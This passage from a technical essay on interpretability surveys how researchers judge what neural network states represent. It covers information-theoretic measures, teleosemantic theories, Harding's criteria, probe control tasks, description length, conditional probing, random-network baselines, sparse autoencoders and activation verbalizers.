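Sensitivity is the share of uncertainty about the feature that knowing the state removes. Specificity is the share of the state's variation that the feature explains. Invariance concerns the variation that remains in the state when the feature is held fixed, and it is 1 when a second feature explains none of that variation. All three range from 0 to 1.

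The fourth kind of evidence, *functionality*, concerns whether later processing uses the state's information about the feature. Pohl and colleagues give no comparable formula for it, because statistics alone cannot establish use. For example, activity may spill over from an area that represents an apple's ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision to eat the apple. Activity in the neighbouring area would then predict both the ripeness and the decision without being functional. Intervening on that area to see whether the decision changes could reveal this.

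A state can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Suppose a unit is 1 for red playing cards and 0 for black ones. Its specificity to the suit is 1, because the suit explains all its variation, but its sensitivity is only 1/2, because it supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the suit. The two small networks provide further examples, with $K$ as the other feature:

| State | Sensitivity to $Y$ | Specificity to $Y$ | Invariance to $K$ | Functional? |
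|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units of network A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Network B's unit | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 | No |
| One unit holding $Y$ and one holding random noise | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Depends on later layers |

The pair in network A and the pair with the noisy unit have the same specificity, but the state in A fails the test of invariance because the rest of the variation comes from $K$, while the state in the other pair passes because the rest comes from noise.

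Sensitivity can also be misleading if the experimenter leaves out a relevant feature. If all the apples in an experiment are red when ripe and green when unripe, a brain response to colour will also be sensitive to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend *conditional sensitivity*, $I(Y;Z\mid N)/H(Y\mid N)$, which measures how much information the response carries about ripeness among apples of the same colour. The experimenter can measure it only if she thinks to account for colour and has a variety of apple that can be green when ripe.

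Research on number shows that a neural state can be sensitive and functional while its content remains in dispute. Activity in the parietal cortex varies with the number of items a person or monkey sees. Stimulating this area in people impaired their processing of number, and inactivating its number-sensitive neurons in monkeys stopped the animals' behavioural responses to number. But in one study, the number that parts of the area responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items, so the area may represent a mixture of number and size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that it might represent number specifically only when the task requires it.

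These measures don't solve the disjunction problem. In the photographs described above, the unit's sensitivity to faces is 0.61, its specificity is 0.63, and its invariance to outlets is 0. For "face or outlet", sensitivity and specificity are both 1. An interpreter who looks for the best scores will again choose "face or outlet", the content under which the unit is never wrong. Pohl and colleagues don't expect perfect sensitivity, since representations can be inaccurate. They also say their framework isn't meant to settle what a representation is.

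Pohl and colleagues note that specificity and invariance for complex features tend to increase along the brain's visual pathway, although sensitivity cannot. In a language model, specificity and invariance are the same at every injective layer, because the layer's state has the same entropy as the input. With 1,024 equally likely statements, half of them true, every such layer has a specificity to truth of 1/10, even in an untrained network. The measures can still distinguish single units or directions, which do not preserve the whole input.

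### Fixing content by function

Function offers a way to explain error because a thing can have a function without performing it. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease stops it. On the usual account, the gland has this function because natural selection favoured earlier pineal glands for secreting melatonin. *Teleosemantic* theories, which base content on function, treat misrepresentation in a similar way, though they differ over which function matters.

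Dretske's 1981 definition left no room for false information. In his later work, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1986 he allowed a state to acquire such a function through conditioning. For example, an animal might learn to press a lever for food when a light comes on. If a brain state comes to trigger the press because it indicates the light, it acquires the function of indicating the light. If a loud noise later triggers the same state in the dark, the state misrepresents the light as being on.

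Ruth Millikan looks instead at the *consumer* of a state, the part of the system that responds to it. The state is about whatever must be true for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that led to its selection. In a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, the consumer is the snapping mechanism, which helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food. The content is therefore "food", and a frog that snaps at a passing pellet has misrepresented it. Karen Neander starts from the mechanism that produces the state. For Neander, the content is "small, dark, moving thing", which is true of the pellet, so the frog has not misrepresented it.

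PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* says the main objection to these theories is that functions are too indeterminate to fix content. The disagreement about the frog illustrates this objection, because the frog's history and behaviour are the same on both accounts.

Nicholas Shea (2018) argues that a state represents a feature if it correlates with the feature and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason rather than by coincidence. A task function is a robust pattern of behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised, so the theory also applies to systems that learn but did not evolve.

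### Training as selection

In a trained network, the obvious counterpart to selection is training. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the error on the training data. If those data included outlets labelled "no face", the unit survived training because its response to faces reduced the error, even though its response to outlets increased it. That is a reason to say that the unit's function is to indicate faces and that its response to outlets is a mistake. If the data contained no outlets, training never penalised the response to them, and the training history gives less reason to choose one of the two contents over the other.

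The analogy with natural selection is imperfect because gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, whereas natural selection favours some organisms over others. Theories that accept learning as a source of function can allow for this difference. But Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. They can also learn a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, and it is unclear whether this counts as stabilisation. Selection may also operate on whole models, since people stop using the less successful ones.

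The standard objection to basing content on history is Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of a person. The copy behaves as the person would, but it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. According to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023), most teleosemantic theories, including those of Dretske, Millikan and Shea, ground function in history. Such theories imply that the copy's brain states have no content, at least at first. Some defenders reply that a theory of real organisms doesn't have to deal with imaginary ones.

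The same objection applies to networks. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the weights of the trained face network. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both networks, but on this view only the trained one could be wrong about an outlet. This distinction wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know why the randomly generated network misclassifies outlets.

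Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks it could acquire content by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback, as Landau and Keren explain. This helps less with a network whose weights stay fixed, unless something else stabilises its behaviour, such as people keeping it because it works. The alternative is to base function on a part's present role in the system, which gives both networks the same content. Such an account must explain how a part can still have a role that it fails to play.

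### Harding's three criteria

Harding avoids the question of where functions come from by stipulating the task. The interpreter chooses a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, and asks what the network represents in performing that task. Harding then proposes three criteria, which she offers as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition:

- *Information*: the network's states carry information about the feature.
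- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for a state to misrepresent the feature.

She makes each of them testable with probes. The information criterion is met if an interpreter can train a probe whose average loss on new inputs is below a chosen threshold.

Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the feature. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for them. Let $\mathcal{G}_Y$ be the set of probes for $Y$ that could plausibly resemble the network's own decoding. She suggests two provisional restrictions on the set: its probes should be linear, and none should be larger than another of the same type that does at least as well. A probe $g$ turns the state $h$ into probabilities $g(h)$ for the values of $Y$. An intervention $a$, which changes $h$ to $a(h)$, *ablates* the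 feature if every successful probe in the set becomes less certain:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big).$$

It must also leave other features alone. For every other feature $N$ and every successful probe $g_N$ in the corresponding set,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g_N(h)\,\|\,g_N(a(h))\big) \approx 0.$$

The network uses the information on a given input if ablating it makes the output worse in the way we would expect from losing that information. Suppose a model must continue "the man with the children", and the feature is whether the subject is singular. If ablation changes the model's probabilities from 99% for "is" and 1% for "are" to 50% each, that is evidence that the model uses the information. If they change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may be worse, but the model still predicts a singular verb.

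To test for misrepresentation, Harding replaces ablation with correction. Let $p$ give the true value of the feature, with a probability of 1 for a word that is certainly a noun. An intervention *corrects* the state if it moves every successful probe's answer closer to the truth,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,g(a(h))\big) < \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,g(h)\big),$$

while again leaving other features alone. The state misrepresents the feature if this correction improves the output in an expected way.

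One can look for such an intervention by gradient descent on the state, with the network's weights fixed. Each step changes the state to reduce the probe's error about $Y$. Harding proposes adding a penalty for changing the outputs of probes for other features, so that the search avoids altering those features.

### What would count as misrepresentation

Harding's example is a version of BERT that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose a probe on one of BERT's states gives "verb" 90% and "noun" 10%. If the state is changed so that the probe gives "noun" 40%, the probe's divergence from the truth falls from 3.32 bits to 1.32 bits, so the change is a correction for this probe. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", and other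 features have stayed the same, the original state misrepresented the word as a verb.

If the answer does not change, the proposed explanation fails for that state, even though the probe's reading was wrong. In Network B, for example, correcting the unit never changes the output, so by Harding's test the unit sometimes fails to match $Y$ but never misrepresents it. If the probe had already given "noun" with certainty, there would be nothing to correct, and the mistake would have to have another source. In the first version of the paper, Harding held that misrepresentation is precisely what explains a failure on a particular input. In the later version, Harding calls it one source of failure, which is more plausible, since a network can also give the wrong answer when its state is correct.

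An improved answer isn't conclusive either, because BERT has only two possible answers here and any disturbance large enough to change a wrong answer will make it right. The researcher should compare the correction with random changes of the same size, which Harding recommends as a baseline for unwanted effects on other features. She could also apply the same change to sentences that really are ungrammatical. If BERT began to label those grammatical too, the change would have made it more likely to label sentences grammatical in general, without correcting how it represents "waltzes".

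Copying in a state from another sentence is a less direct test. Harding points out that this shows what would happen if the network represented the word as it did in the other sentence. That is the same as representing it correctly only if the other state was correct, which a researcher investigating errors cannot assume.

### Does the third criterion add anything?

In principle, requiring that a state be able to misrepresent a feature adds little to requiring that the network use the state's information about it. Suppose the network uses this information, and a researcher can change the state so that probes read a false value and the output gets worse. Reversing the change corrects the state and improves the output, so the altered state misrepresented the feature. Any state that passes this more demanding test of use can therefore misrepresent, even if it never does so on ordinary inputs.

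The correcting intervention tests whether a particular wrong value caused a particular wrong answer, which ablation cannot do because it shows only that the output depends on information about the part of speech. The two tests can conflict on the same input. Changing the probe's reading of "waltzes" from 90% "verb" to 60% also makes the probe less certain, so it counts as both correction and ablation. If BERT's answer improves, the state misrepresents the word, but by the strict definition BERT did not use the information on that input, because ablation did not make the output worse. Harding therefore tests use mainly on inputs that the network gets right and misrepresentation on those it gets wrong.

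The interpreter, however, supplies the standard of correctness. In the face network, an interpreter who chooses "face" as the feature can label outlets "no face", correct the unit and see the network's answer improve. On this description, the unit misrepresents the outlet as a face. If she chooses "face or outlet" instead, the unit is already correct, and the error is in the later layers, which wrongly produce the answer "face" from an accurate signal. Both descriptions fit every intervention on the unit, so Harding's test can locate an error only after someone has decided what the unit is supposed to represent. Harding acknowledges that her criteria offer little guidance on how to fix determinate content. She also suggests that when two features are correlated in the training data and nobody can change one without the other, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the network represents.

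The test also depends on the choice of probes, though less than ordinary probing does. A probe's mistake counts as the network's mistake only if correcting the state improves the output, and every plausible probe must agree, so an interpreter can't rely on a single convenient one. But the interpreter still decides which probes are plausible. Network A, for example, fails the Information criterion for $Y$ with linear logistic probes but passes it with two-layer probes.

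Even then, network A fails the test of use, because any intervention that ablates $Y$ also alters $K$ or $Y$ XOR $K$. Harding treats the requirement to preserve every other feature as an ideal that experiments approximate, and lets the interpreter choose which features to protect. An interpreter who protects only $K$ can ablate $Y$ by changing the encrypted unit, which makes the output worse, but one who also protects $Y$ XOR $K$ cannot ablate $Y$ at all.

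## How strong the decoder may be, and what to compare it with

Whether network A passes Harding's information criterion depends on which probes the interpreter allows, and the same problem arises with large language models. A weak probe may miss information that is in the network's state. A strong probe may itself do most of the computation needed to identify the feature, though its success on new inputs still shows that the information was in the state. For example, suppose the state only identifies the current word, and the probe learns from its training labels that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. The probe has then learned some grammar, but its accuracy is not evidence that the network has learned any.

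Researchers have proposed several remedies, each of which replaces the probe's accuracy with a different quantity. An interpreter who adopts one also changes what she means by "carries information".

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe could learn labels unrelated to grammar. They studied ELMo, a language model that gives every word a fixed vector and then processes the sentence in two further layers, whose states also depend on the surrounding words. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. One word's tag doesn't help predict another's, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word from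 its state and memorising its tag.

*Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
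| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real tags than the ordinary linear probe, but it was far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help here. It lowered the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe from 4.5 to 4.1.

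The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger probe often tagged a name such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural, and the linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself.

However, selective probes can miss information. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the best one with hidden layers was right 92.8% of the time. A simpler probe, which scored each pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations, was right 91.0% of the time. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

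Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The second layer was more selective only because accuracy on the random tags was lower there, at 65.2% against 71.2%. A layer can therefore be more selective because words are harder to identify from it, even though their parts of speech are no easier to read. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, and they do not settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

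Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to using a control task as one. English uses "love" as both a noun and a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best possible solver memorises the vocabulary and guesses the most frequent tag for new words, so the task does not much resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its method prompts the language model for the labels instead of adding a classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Random tags depend on which word is present, and the state carries information about that.

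A control task is more convincing when it is designed around the shortcut that the interpreter suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label. A second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. To beat the second control, a probe had to distinguish successful from unsuccessful states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat it, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

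### Counting the cost of learning

A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags needs many examples or many finely set weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting that cost in bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the internal states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. If they already shared a probe $q$, she would need

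$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(y_i\mid h_i)$$

bits, which is the probe's total log loss. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message must also include whatever he needs to obtain it.

In the *online code*, Bob trains the probe himself. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any help from the states, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe $q_1$ on those labels, and she uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until block $S$:

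$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 q_i(\text{block } i+1 \mid \text{its states}).$$

If a probe learns quickly, the later labels soon take few bits to send. Voita and Titov's experiment had 45 tags and about 950,000 words, and the first block, 0.1% of the data, took about 5,000 bits. They also used a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the weights explicitly. Weights that can vary without making the predictions worse need little precision, so they take few bits to send.

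Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

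At the first layer, the real tags took about 0.10 bits per word to encode and the random ones about 0.54. The variational code also pruned the probe as it trained. The first-layer probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

For the fixed vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags than on parts of speech, although the code for the random tags was 75% longer. Voita and Titov call the accuracy misleading and the code length correct. Someone interested in mutual information would disagree, because accuracy reflects how much the vectors determine, and a word's fixed vector fully determines its random tag but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Code length reflects how simple the relation between vector and tag is.

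Description length was more stable than accuracy. On the fixed vectors, accuracy favoured the wrong task, by Voita and Titov's standard, for eight of ten probe sizes and shapes, while code length never did. Accuracy also ranked ELMo's two upper layers differently depending on the random seed. But the interpreter still has to choose a kind of probe and a way of training it, and the result depends on how many labels Alice sends. As she sends more, the extra code length due to learning is spread over more labels, so the code length per label approaches the loss of the best probe in the family, provided that training finds it. The code length saved per label by using the states then approaches usable information. Description length therefore differs from usable information mainly when data are limited, when a state carries more information about a feature if a learner can find the feature more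 easily.

### What the state adds to a baseline

Selectivity leaves word identity in the state and tries to correct for it afterwards. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead give word identity to the probe from the start. Let $B$ be a baseline, such as the word's fixed vector. Researchers often train one probe on the state $Z$ and another on $B$, and subtract the second score from the first. This penalises a state for lacking something that $B$ has, even if it also has something that $B$ lacks. In *conditional probing*, one probe reads $B$ and $Z$ side by side, while the other reads $B$ with zeros in place of $Z$. With log loss as the score, the difference estimates

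$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B,Z),$$

the usable information about $Y$ that $Z$ adds to $B$.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. In an imaginary language, every word is a noun or a verb. In running text, 40% of words are always nouns, 40% are always verbs, and 20% are ambiguous and equally often either. The vocabulary is large, and every word in the test also occurs in the training data. Consider three possible layers, whose states hold different things:

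- The *word layer* holds the identity of the word and nothing about its context.
- The *context layer* holds the correct part of speech for ambiguous words, and a 0 for all other words.
- The *dictionary layer* holds what a dictionary would list: noun, verb or either.

A probe on the word layer correctly labels all the unambiguous words and half of the ambiguous ones, so it scores 90%. A probe on the context layer correctly labels all the ambiguous words and half of the unambiguous ones, so it scores 60%. In the control task, each word has a random label of "noun" or "verb". The baseline uses only the word's identity and scores 90%.

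| Invented example | Word layer | Context layer | Dictionary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on part of speech | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on random labels | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Selectivity | −10 | about 10 | about 40 |
| Accuracy minus the baseline's accuracy | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Gain when added to the baseline | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The word layer has higher raw accuracy than the context layer, but scores lower on both selectivity and the conditional measure. The dictionary layer shows that these two remedies are not interchangeable. It has the highest selectivity because it keeps the word's usual part of speech but not the word's identity, yet it adds nothing for a probe that is already given the word. Only the context layer adds information for such a probe, but simple subtraction makes it look the worst of the three.

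The probe must also be able to combine the baseline with the state. In network A, if the baseline is $K$, the other unit adds 1 bit about $Y$ for a two-layer probe but 0 bits for a linear probe with a logistic output. A conditional score of 0 can therefore still be due to a weak probe.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to return to the question about ELMo that selectivity had left open. For a word's broad part of speech, subtracting the score of the baseline, the fixed vectors, from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, and for a finer set of tags 0.21 and 0.20. The second layer had scored much higher on selectivity, but the conditional results give no sign that it adds more than the first. Differences of 0.01 bits may be estimation error. For sentiment, the conditional score came out 0.01 below the subtracted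 one, although the true value cannot be lower, because a probe can always ignore the baseline.

In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information that depends on context lasts into deeper layers. Later layers mostly lose the information that the fixed vectors already supply, whereas simple subtraction had given the common impression that they lose part-of-speech information in general. Conditioning did not change the pattern for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

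### If the aim is mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues showed that ruling out the best probe can only loosen an estimate of mutual information, so a probe used for that purpose should not be restricted. Hewitt and Liang distrust strong probes because, if a state preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and colleagues reject mutual information as the goal because a table that assigned a unique whole number to every sentence would have as much mutual information as BERT's states, though the states are far more useful.

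In practice, restricting the probe may reduce accuracy only slightly. A probe with ten hidden units tagged parts of speech nearly as well as one with a thousand, and with few labelled examples a smaller probe may even predict better, which would tighten the bound. But for sentence structure, the simplest probes were noticeably less accurate.

The two sides have no mathematical disagreement once each says which quantity it means. Network A has 1 bit of mutual information about $Y$ and 0 bits of usable information for linear logistic probes, and both numbers are right. The two sides can still disagree about which number supports the claim that a network has learned grammar. Mutual information cannot support the claim if an untrained network has just as much, but usable information can, provided the researcher justifies the family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not say which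 family is correct, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the network holds the feature. If the hypothesis is that the network's later layers read the feature in that form, a probe's score cannot confirm it, and the researcher needs to intervene on the network.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so probing it shows how much of a probe's score can come from the input, the architecture and the probe itself. Scores on random networks are often high. Even a random network gives different words different states, so a probe can learn the labels of common words. Random layers also mix in information from neighbouring words, which helps the probe label ambiguous words. They can also make a feature easier for a probe to read. For example, if network A's two units fed into a layer of many ReLU units with random weights, a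 linear probe could almost certainly recover $Y$, because some of those units would respond only when both inputs are 1.

Voita and Titov tested a version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Probes tagged parts of speech with 91.3% accuracy from the word vectors, 95.7% from the random first layer and 97.8% from the trained first layer. The random layer thus accounted for more than half of the improvement over the word vectors. For naming the type of a phrase, the figures were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so the random layer contributed little.

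Description length usually separated the networks more clearly. For phrase types, the online code took 1,081 thousand bits with the random first layer and 570 thousand with the trained one. But on one task, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one (56.8 thousand bits against 54.3 thousand), although the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

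*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should turn such comparisons into formal tests. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper calls an explanation a "dead salmon" if a method produces it for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

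In the proposed test, the interpreter applies her method to the trained network and obtains a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy. She then applies it to $M$ randomised networks and obtains $T_1,\dots,T_M$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+\#\{m : T_m \ge T\}}{M+1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, there would be at most a 5% chance of $\hat{p}$ being 0.05 or lower. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

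The paper reports three trials with 100 random networks each. In the first, linear probes read the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's states, averaged over all tokens. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. In the second, on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from the states for their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The trained token vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores.

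In all three trials, a comparison with guessing would have overstated what the trained layers contributed. But failing the test is not evidence that a layer lacks the feature. The paper warns against drawing that conclusion from the result on parts of speech, since much of the information is already in the token vectors. The result on sentiment also does not establish that training added nothing, since a test with more sentences might detect a difference, and the advantage over random networks grew in later layers.

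The choice of random network also determines what the test measures. Randomising the whole network tests the effect of all the training, while keeping the trained token vectors, as in the third trial, tests only what the later layers add. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the internal states. This could test a claim about single units, but it would be useless with an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights.

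*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, including restricted probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the possible objection that better methods, not more statistics, will remove these errors. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

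### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders, which have no labels to memorise, find much of interest in a random network. They used Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the internal states of each trained model and of three random versions: one with the weights it had before training, one with every weight redrawn at random, and one that kept the trained token vectors but redrew the rest. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent meaning.

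Heap and colleagues scored 100 dictionary features from each autoencoder. A language model read passages on which a dictionary feature was strong and wrote a description of the feature. Given passages with certain tokens marked, it then judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at all the layers tested, while those for the control were near chance. Descriptions can therefore be as accurate for dictionary features from a random network as for those from a trained one. The score also doesn't always reveal a bad autoencoder. In a one-billion-weight model, it hardly changed when Heap and colleagues made the dictionary so small that the autoencoder copied the states poorly.

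A dictionary feature's description may be accurate but trivial. In an untrained network, one dictionary feature responded strongly to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Heap and colleagues measured this pattern by calculating the entropy of each dictionary feature's strength across different tokens. The entropy is 0 if the dictionary feature responds to only one token, and higher if the response is spread over many. In trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers, and some dictionary features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. In random networks, the average stayed lower, and dictionary features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse descriptions.

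One possible explanation for the high scores is that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are not zero. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is still a sum of a few dictionary entries, with $WD$ as the new dictionary. Random networks may also add sparsity of their own. In a simulation, Heap and colleagues passed both sparse and unstructured inputs through a small random network, and autoencoders found the outputs almost equally easy to describe with a few entries. They do not settle which explanation accounts for the results in language models.

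Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers by the quality of the descriptions. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, random networks also scored relatively poorly in the smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to a single input token, so the input contains less structure that a random network could simply pass on. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find more in trained language models than in random ones, but they object to treating a high average score as evidence of this.

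## Whether a language model used as decoder reports its own knowledge

In Heap and colleagues' experiments, a language model described dictionary features after reading passages that strongly activated them, without receiving any internal state. A verbalizer receives an internal state and answers questions about it in words, so the interpreter need not choose a feature in advance or collect labels for it. But a verbalizer has usually learned from much of the same text as the network it describes, so a correct answer may come from its own training rather than from the state.

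### How verbalizers work

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, compares two kinds of verbalizer. Both take states from one model, the *target*, and insert them into the computation of a second model, often a copy of the first.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) needs no training if the target and the verbalizer are copies of the same model. The interpreter writes a prompt for the verbalizer, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces the verbalizer's state at one token with a state from the target. The verbalizer then completes the sentence. If the models differ, the interpreter must first fit a linear map (with a constant added) from the target's states to the verbalizer's.

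Pan and colleagues (2024) trained the verbalizer to answer questions about the target's states, a task they called LatentQA. They used conversations in which the target had received an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The verbalizer was given the states from such a conversation and asked about the assistant's tone. The researchers knew the right answer because they knew the instruction.

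Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the verbalizer predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the states it receives. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The prompt for an activation oracle contains a placeholder token for each state, followed by an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's state $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

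$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

### Answers that need no internal state

Suppose the target processes "United States" and the interpreter asks the verbalizer which currency the country uses. The verbalizer could answer correctly from a state that only identified the country, because it can supply the dollar itself. A linear probe, by contrast, has learned only from its labelled examples, so it can name the currency of a country outside those examples only if the states already group countries by currency. In Dretske's definition, the information a signal carries depends on $k$, what the receiver already knows, and a language model's $k$ includes a large part of what people have published.

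Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on six kinds of fact, such as the currency of a country and the sport of an athlete. For comparison, they gave the same language model only the question and the text that the target had read. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds.

| Method | What it receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on LatentQA | States at all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
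| Patchscopes | State at one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No verbalizer | Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst despite a generous scoring rule. Li and colleagues inserted the state at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer.

The averages for Llama are equal, but the scores on some tasks differ. The tuned verbalizer did better than the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Equal averages also do not prove that the verbalizer did not use the target's knowledge. Target and verbalizer began as copies, so they had largely the same knowledge, and the score would be similar whichever model's knowledge produced the answers. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the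 input.

The text-only model had the exact input, whereas a verbalizer has only the target's states. By the injectivity theorem, a state determines the input in principle, but a verbalizer might not be able to recover it. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from states. They applied it to the target's states at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama that had no access to the states. Its scores on the six kinds of fact again averaged 0.64. Reconstruction from a single token's state was less accurate, but the answers still matched those of Patchscopes on about half the tasks.

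A verbalizer could therefore succeed by inferring what text the target model was given and answering from the verbalizer's own knowledge. This is often called *text inversion*. The experiment shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that verbalizers actually do it.

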